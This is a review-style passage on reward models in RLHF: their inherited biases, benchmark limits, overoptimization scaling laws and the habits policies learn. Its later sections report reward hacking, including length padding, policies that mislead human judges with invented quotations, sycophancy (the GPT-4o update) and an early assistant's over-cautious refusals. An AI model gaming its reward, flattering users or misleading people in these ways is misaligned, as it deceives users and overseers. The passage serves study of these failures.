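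Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran the third test in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first used ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Before any preference training, the pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

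The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the final gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 pairs. A small preference dataset therefore leaves more of the base model's biases in place, even if every label is correct.

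The question of what the greatest thing ever is has no right answer, so these leanings are differences in values, not mistakes about quality. The tests used mostly single words, and it is unclear how much the leanings affect the scores of long answers. Christian and colleagues do establish that identical preference data can produce systematically different rewards, so a bias found in an audit may not have come from the labellers.

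### What benchmark accuracy hides

RewardBench reuses prompts from existing tests, and by early 2025 the best reward models scored 95% or more on it. On RewardBench 2, where about 70% of the prompts are new questions from real users, Malik and colleagues found scores about 20 points lower on average. The drop may be due to contamination, where the old prompts or very similar ones were in the training data. Developers may also have chosen their data and settings to score well on the old benchmark, or the new test may be harder.

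Some of the drop comes from the format. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, while in most of RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four. If a model scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it scores the correct answer above all three only 73% of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent because they share the same correct answer. This makes the effect of the format smaller, but it could still be many points.

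The scores by subject also suggest that models score lower on the new benchmark because it is harder. One 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, a leader on the old benchmark, averaged 75.3 on the new one. It scored 91.7 on recognizing answers that stay on topic, even though those prompts were new and had four responses each, so new prompts alone don't make scores collapse. It scored only 37.5 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, which the old benchmark did not test.

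Some evidence suggests that developers had fitted their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and they mention such fitting as a possible reason. Wu and colleagues found a shortcut in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score fell from 95% to 73%, while the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model's score did not fall. The drop doesn't prove contamination, because boxed answers may also accompany correct solutions in many other datasets.

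RewardBench 2's greater difficulty probably accounts for most of the 20-point gap, and fitting to the old benchmark adds an unknown amount. The new benchmark changed the prompts, the subjects and the number of responses at once, so its scores can't separate these causes. A cleaner test would collect new prompts using the old benchmark's procedure and keep everything else the same.

Ranking models by accuracy can also give the wrong order. Of the seven scalar reward models that Wu and colleagues tested, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate for 18 of the 28 edits.

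## Experiments that compare a policy's reward with a second judge

An audit can find only the errors that someone thought to test for, but training a policy against a reward model can turn up any kind of text that raises the score, including kinds that no auditor would write. To measure how much of the rise in reward reflects better responses, researchers score the policy's responses again with a judge that was not used in training. This judge can be a reward model trained on other data, a larger reward model, a set of tasks with known answers, or a group of people.

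### Two reward models from one dataset

The most direct test of whether a reward model's overfitting carries over to the policy is in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies with PPO against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the first model gave higher scores on average.

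The first model's score can be written as V + S + E1 and the second's as V + S + E2, where V is the response's true value, S is an error that both models make, and E1 and E2 are errors specific to each model's half of the data. The gap between the scores is E1 − E2. PPO favours responses with a high E1 but has no information about E2, so a growing gap means that the policy is gaining reward from accidental features of the first half, such as mislabelled pairs.

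The shared error S cancels out of the gap between the two models' scores. If labellers in both halves tended to choose longer answers, both models would reward length, and a policy that padded its answers would raise both scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two models may fail in the same ways. The models had much in common, including earlier training on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The experiment limited responses to 32 tokens, which left little room for padding. But each model was trained on only half of the comparisons, so the gap may exaggerate the sample-specific errors that a model trained on all of them would make.

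The close early agreement followed by a widening gap suggests that the errors were small on familiar responses and grew as the policy moved towards higher scores. If V and E1 were instead independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25 and no shared error, a fifth of every gain would be false from the beginning. A response scoring 1 above average would be worth 0.8 on average, and one scoring 2 above average would be worth 1.6. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, although such pairs may simply be harder to tell apart.

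Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly under the largest one, and they conclude that larger reward models are more robust. The smaller policies were also less stable in training, probably because 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the responses in the comparison data.

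### A larger reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. It scored pairs of responses and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold score is the true reward by definition in this simulation, so any disagreement with it counts as an error of the proxy.

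With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimization cancels the gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. The PPO curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

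Bai and colleagues give a reason for using the square root. A small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward should therefore grow linearly with d while the changes are small, and in their runs it roughly did.

The gold score on the best-of-n curve peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold score at that peak is 1.25. With β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and the gold score is 1. Raising β by a quarter cuts the number of samples at the peak almost tenfold, because n grows exponentially with the divergence.

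For PPO, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 55 and a gold score of 1.1. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Knowing a safe KL limit for one method therefore gives little information about what limit is safe for the other.

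Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO formula also fits results from training without a separate reward model. In the summarization runs described earlier, which used DPO and its variants, Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula fit win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

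Random noise in the proxy probably can't explain the fall by itself, since Kwa and colleagues proved that the true value can keep rising when errors are independent and light-tailed. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" may no longer hold.

### Model size and number of comparisons

With 90,000 training comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count increased, so larger proxies allowed more optimization and a higher gold score. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a better position, gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

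Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed less regular trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Small datasets also mean fewer weight updates, so Gao and colleagues tried training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons. The held-out loss was 0.684, against 0.686 after one epoch and 0.693 for guessing, and the gold score didn't change. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score. Repeating the data did no visible harm here, although it did in InstructGPT's reward model training. The difference may be because the gold model's labels contained no noise.

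Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with current models and looked for the missing law for data. Their theory treats the value of each response as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, they can support a gain of at most

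σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). It makes sense, then, to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the dataset. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled M comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score across dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained 57%. After the researchers randomized the labels according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the curve still explained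 about 95%.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fits nearly as well as one in √(log M), so the exact form is uncertain. Both imply steeply diminishing returns. √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the 500-fold increase in data.

It is also unclear whether the gains came from new prompts, more comparisons or more weight updates. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and used 600 comparisons per weight update. The smallest run therefore had two prompts and one update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. The four-epoch test by Gao and colleagues is some evidence that updates alone don't explain the improvement, but neither experiment separates the effect of new prompts from that of more comparisons on existing prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and trained no policy, so their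 results support an effect of data but don't test the PPO curve.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

If the gold score falls because the policy reaches unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of those responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the effect. If the distances add up and α and β stay the same, splitting the training into k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the PPO example above, four rounds would add about 1.5 to a score of 1.1.

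Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters and proxies with 70 million or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, every method they tried for combining old and new comparisons kept the score positive past that point when each round started from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

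Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model four times as much data as in the first, so part of the gain came from having more data. But the reward model also improved when Wolf and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and used only the latest comparisons, which shows that fresh responses help even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one.

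Bai and colleagues had already tested whether fresher data helps when the amount of data is held fixed. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. They trained another using the same number of comparisons, divided equally among responses from the early models, from best-of-n sampling and from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

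The starting policy for each round also mattered. Returning to the original policy every time and keeping only the improved reward model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

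The prediction by Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues training the policy from the previous round, and that setup failed here. The formula may still hold when each round is short. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round, long enough for the first reward model's errors to do lasting damage. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy therefore has to stop each round before the true reward falls, and that fall is hard to detect without a second judge.

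### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit of a refreshed reward model from the original comparisons. A reward model that can't be accurate everywhere has to compromise, and ordinary training makes it most accurate on the starting policy's responses. Their method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy π would be likelier to write than the starting policy π0. The weight on each pair's loss is

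w = [π(y_c) · π(y_r)] / [π0(y_c) · π0(y_r)].

If the current policy produces the chosen response three times as often as before and the rejected response half as often, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. In a toy problem with a very small reward network, three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to optimal, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues reported large gains on summarization. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold judge and measured how often it preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries. The win rate rose from 62.9% for PPO to 73.6% with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 80.5% to 89.6% with a Qwen model. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points.

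It is doubtful that the reweighting caused most of this. The probability of a long response is a product over its tokens, so the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few pairs would dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times likelier then counts at most 1.4% more than before. They also changed the KL penalty, which in each new round measures the distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. Their ablation, with one run per method, tests that change separately:

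| Method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained in two rounds. Changing the exponent on the weights moved the win rate by up to four points with no clear pattern, so the remaining differences could be noise. A weaker KL penalty throughout also improved PPO, but less than the full method did. These experiments support training in stages, but they don't establish whether old comparisons can replace new ones, and no weighting can supply information about a kind of response that the dataset lacks.

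### When the reward model and the policy do not match

In the 17 PPO runs described earlier, Malik and colleagues used nine tasks with known answers as the second judge. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that scored 54.1 on these tasks before PPO. Most reward models that shared its origin and training prompts raised its score to about 60.3, the score DPO achieved with the same preference data. These reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so differences in accuracy across that range hardly affected the policy's final score.

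A mismatch between the reward model and the policy in starting model or training prompts affected the policy's performance after training. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when they were among the most accurate on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty with these reward models, but the gap remained. Other reward model benchmarks also failed to predict the gap.

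The same reward models were still useful for best-of-16 sampling, where the 16 candidates came from the Tulu model that PPO started from. This suggests that the reward models scored the starting policy's responses well enough and that their errors mattered only once PPO had moved the policy further from its starting point. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their experiments covered only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, so they don't show what happens when the reward model and policy come from unrelated families.

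Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the top model from a leaderboard. The nine tasks provide good evidence for this in areas such as mathematics and coding. They provide less evidence about tone or padding, where a policy could exploit a reward model without giving more wrong answers.

### How well a gold model represents people

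A gold model is itself a network and makes errors. Gao and colleagues asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small proxy reward model to choose among its answers. From ten samples the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 samples it chose an answer about a pothole that allows water to damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold score rose with heavier optimization, even though the first answer was correct and the second was wrong.

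When the proxy and the gold model share an error, that error counts as true reward, so the simulation understates overoptimization. The risk was probably greatest in the original experiments, where the policy, the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Aouad and colleagues reduced the overlap by using a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated their comparison using GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training data and to judge the results. Their method again beat PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%, but because the same model did both jobs, its biases would still count as quality.

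The gold model can also score a policy too low. A heavily optimized policy may write text unlike anything the gold model was trained on, and part of the fall in gold score could then be the gold model's mistake. The rise and fall of the curves and the benefit of more data have appeared with several gold models, so these findings are fairly secure. The exact position of a peak depends on the judge, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop optimizing a policy meant for people.

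Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with versions of a policy saved at different points in training and choose between their responses. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and compared them with the scores that the reward model predicted. The policy improved in the crowdworkers' judgement, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

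A significant part of the shortfall came from how the reward model was tested. It had scored single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the policy over several turns. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the predicted improvement was smaller, though still larger than the one people saw. Counting only which response scored higher, and not by how much, made little difference. The rest of the gap may therefore reflect responses that the reward model rated more highly than people did. Inconsistent human choices may also contribute, because they pull win rates towards 50% and make any real improvement look smaller.

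## What policies learn from reward model errors

A second judge can show how much of a policy's reward is false, but researchers have to read the policy's output and count recurring traits to learn how it gets that reward. Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing what the developer intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describes the amplification of surface traits, such as length or deference, as its most common form.

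These habits can come from overfitting, from a spurious correlation in the preference data, or from the raters' own tastes. The tests in the last two sections can help tell these causes apart. Scoring responses with a reward model trained on other comparisons can reveal overfitting, and having people choose between edited responses can distinguish a spurious correlation from a shared taste. Few published cases include both tests.

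### How a policy finds a rewarded habit

Variation among a policy's own responses is enough for it to learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Suppose 1% of its responses end with a compliment to the user, and the reward model scores these 0.5 higher than otherwise identical responses. In a batch of 512 responses, about five contain the compliment. Their scores also differ for many other reasons, but over many batches they average 0.5 more than the rest. PPO therefore tends to give them a positive advantage, which makes every token in them more likely. Most of those tokens also occur in responses that scored below average, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. But the compliment's tokens occur almost only in the favoured responses, so their probability keeps rising, and the next batch contains more compliments to reinforce.

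The growth is easy to miss at first. If 1% of responses contain a compliment and each update multiplies the odds of one by 1.1, the share reaches only 9% after 24 updates, but about 50% after 48 and 99% after 96.

A KL penalty stops this growth at some point, and the formula for the best policy gives the final share. That policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. If a share p of the starting policy's responses has the habit, the habit earns a bonus b, and all else is equal, the new share is

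p · exp(b/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(b/β)).

With p = 0.01, b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 148, and the share is 1.48/(0.99 + 1.48), or 60%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the exponential to about 22,000, which raises the share above 99%. The table gives the result for rarer habits with the same bonus.

| Share of responses before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
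| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

If the habit also makes the response worse in a way the reward model detects, only the net bonus counts. A compliment that adds 0.5 to the reward but lowers it by 0.3 in other respects would appear in about 7% of responses at β = 0.1.

Rare habits are even safer in practice than the table suggests, because training may hardly ever sample them, as with the invented file paths in the code-completion experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers gave a language-model judge one bias at a time, toward certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise, and trained policies against it on two datasets. The policies exploited the biases toward certain words and self-praise on both datasets. After a certain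 point in training, the biased judge's score kept rising while the unbiased score stalled or fell. In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those domains for the policy to find it in time, but they did not test this by making the behaviour more common.

Real habits rarely come with all else equal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a rule that covers the general case. Let g be 1 for responses with the habit and 0 for the others. The change in the habit's share is then

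Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over them. When β is large, this is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the habit. Weak optimization therefore amplifies whatever scores higher on average.

The more strongly a policy is optimized, the more its behavior depends on the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0, and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 50% to 38%. At β = 0.25, where optimization is stronger, the charming responses become so frequent that agreement rises to 85%. An audit that compares only average scores would miss this risk, because corrections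 average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.2.

### Longer answers

Writing longer answers is the best-documented habit of this kind. Earlier researchers had noticed that policies do this after reinforcement learning, but had mostly treated it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain length accounts for, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the labels. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, with instructions such as to be unhelpful for the rejected ones.

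| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that goes with length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

Singhal and colleagues estimated the share in the last row by sorting responses into 20-token length groups and comparing the rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The resulting 98% share is uncertain because the old and new responses hardly overlapped in length, so few groups contained enough of both. Tripling the KL penalty increased the overlap, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack,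 the starting policy already wrote close to the length limit, so it had less to gain from longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model and rewarded length alone. A response of n tokens earned 1 − |n/L − 1|, where L is a target length, so with a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token response earned 0.5. They compared the resulting policies with the starting one, using a panel of OpenAI models as simulated human judges.

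| Win rate against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

The length reward contains no information about quality, yet it produced policies about as good as those from the learned reward model. The judges' bias toward length can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward, and the longest-of-eight samples averaged 141 tokens but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to add description to reach the target length. The result is strong evidence against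 these reward models, but it doesn't prove that they learned only length.

The reward models exaggerated a modest pattern in their data. In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The margins on the training pairs help explain why. Most stayed near zero even after five epochs, but in the pairs with large positive margins, the longer response had usually won. When a model gave the rejected response a much higher score, that response was usually the longer one.

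The cause is therefore a correlation between length and preference in the data, which had a large effect because the models learned little else. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the reward models used for PPO stopped training before their held-out accuracy fell. Removing the correlation from the data brought the link between length and reward close to zero on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so some other property of those responses must also have favoured length.

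Raters' tastes may also have played a part, but this is harder to determine. They can't have on RLCD, since no person chose between the responses. In WebGPT, people may have liked length itself or the extra information in longer answers, and the labels don't distinguish the two. PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, length correlated with the score at about −0.3, and the policy's answers did not get longer.

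### Persuasion without correctness

Padding is easy to see, but a policy might also learn to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a policy answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They hired people to judge 250 responses per task from the policy before and after PPO, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

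| Reward used in training | Change in how often people approved | Wrong responses that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. After PPO, the policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO and tried more tests, so they had not become careless.

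Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts. They read the project's code and found that during PPO both reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The policy also received little of the story, because the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained the answer. In the critics' reruns, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

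They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they kept the new model but shortened the inputs again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

These results show that a policy able to earn reward by being right will often do so. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and ran no human study, so the results don't settle whether the policy also becomes more persuasive when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues count the run with shortened inputs as free of reward hacking because accuracy did not fall as the score rose, but a rising score with flat accuracy is the pattern Wen and colleagues described. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that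 experiment with the full text.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same post on the online forum LessWrong. They argued that they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies with limited computing power also shorten their inputs. This fairly describes some projects, but the original paper did not mention either restriction. The human study is still good evidence that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect errors can mislead people, but it is weak evidence about how often standard training produces such policies.

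None of the three usual causes explains this case well. The general reward model learned from real users' votes, so those users' preference for confident arguments may have contributed. But the model could not have rewarded accuracy even with perfect training data. In the programming task, the reward came from two tests, so there was no reward model to overfit.

### From known errors to new ones

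A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes reward models favour, including things it has never been rewarded for. To study hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models' preferences, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes that experiment and reports that Spanish text led the trained model to produce words for colours, which matched a bias reserved for testing. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment can't show where real reward models' errors come from.

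Real reward models have more errors than one training run reveals. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers listed the exploits a policy had found and built about 15,000 new preference pairs to correct them. They retrained the reward model on these and the original pairs, which numbered about 30,000, then trained a policy against it. This policy also exploited the reward model, but mostly in different ways, so the correction seems to have fixed many of the errors it targeted but left others for the policy to find. The experiment doesn't separate errors due to overfitting from errors due to correlations in the data.

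### Anthropic's over-cautious assistants

Early in Anthropic's 2022 project to develop an assistant, many policies gave nearly the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, if a user expressed even mild displeasure, they recommended therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues traced this habit to how they had collected their comparisons.

For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. Training treated the other response as the better one. This method was good for finding weaknesses, but it made the conversations get worse as they went on and produced few excellent replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a policy that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, but the reward model had little basis for scoring such a reply above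 a flat refusal.

Refusing is also easy to learn because the policy only has to recognize that a request might be harmful, whereas being helpful requires a different answer each time. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

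The main cause was a gap in the data, together with a correlation between refusing and being the less harmful response. Raters' tastes are an unlikely cause, because nobody had asked the crowdworkers to choose the best reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues also present no evidence of overfitting in these runs. Their account doesn't establish whether, or how far, the reward model was wrong. If refusing is the least harmful response, the reward model scored it correctly, and the error was in how much weight the training gave to harmlessness.

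### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is agreeing with users for the sake of approval, even when they are wrong, and audits have found that some reward models reward it. To test whether this changes a policy's behaviour, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions that each included a mistaken hint from the user. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to responses from an ordinary policy. Larger values of n made the policy agree more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

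Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the raters. For each pair of responses, one agreeing and one correcting, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the average is positive, a Bradley-Terry model that fits the raters perfectly will give agreement the higher average reward. A simple majority for agreement doesn't guarantee this. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and correction gets the higher average reward.

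One paper concludes that sycophancy reflects people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. But its proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and therefore no overfitting. The public reward models in its experiments were trained on finite datasets, and the scores alone don't show how much of the models' bias came from the raters.

In the best-known case from a deployed product, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users'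 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.3 above flattery, while user ratings score flattery 0.5 above the correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.14, and at β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies the odds of the correction over flattery by about 16. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery leads by 0.02, and the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery over the correction by about 1.5. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

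Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

Given the trial, the raters' own tastes are the most likely cause. If the policy had only exploited chance errors in an overfitted reward, new users would have had no reason to prefer it. They may still have liked the update for its other changes and tolerated the flattery. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters especially favor agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but nobody has tested the conjecture on those ratings.

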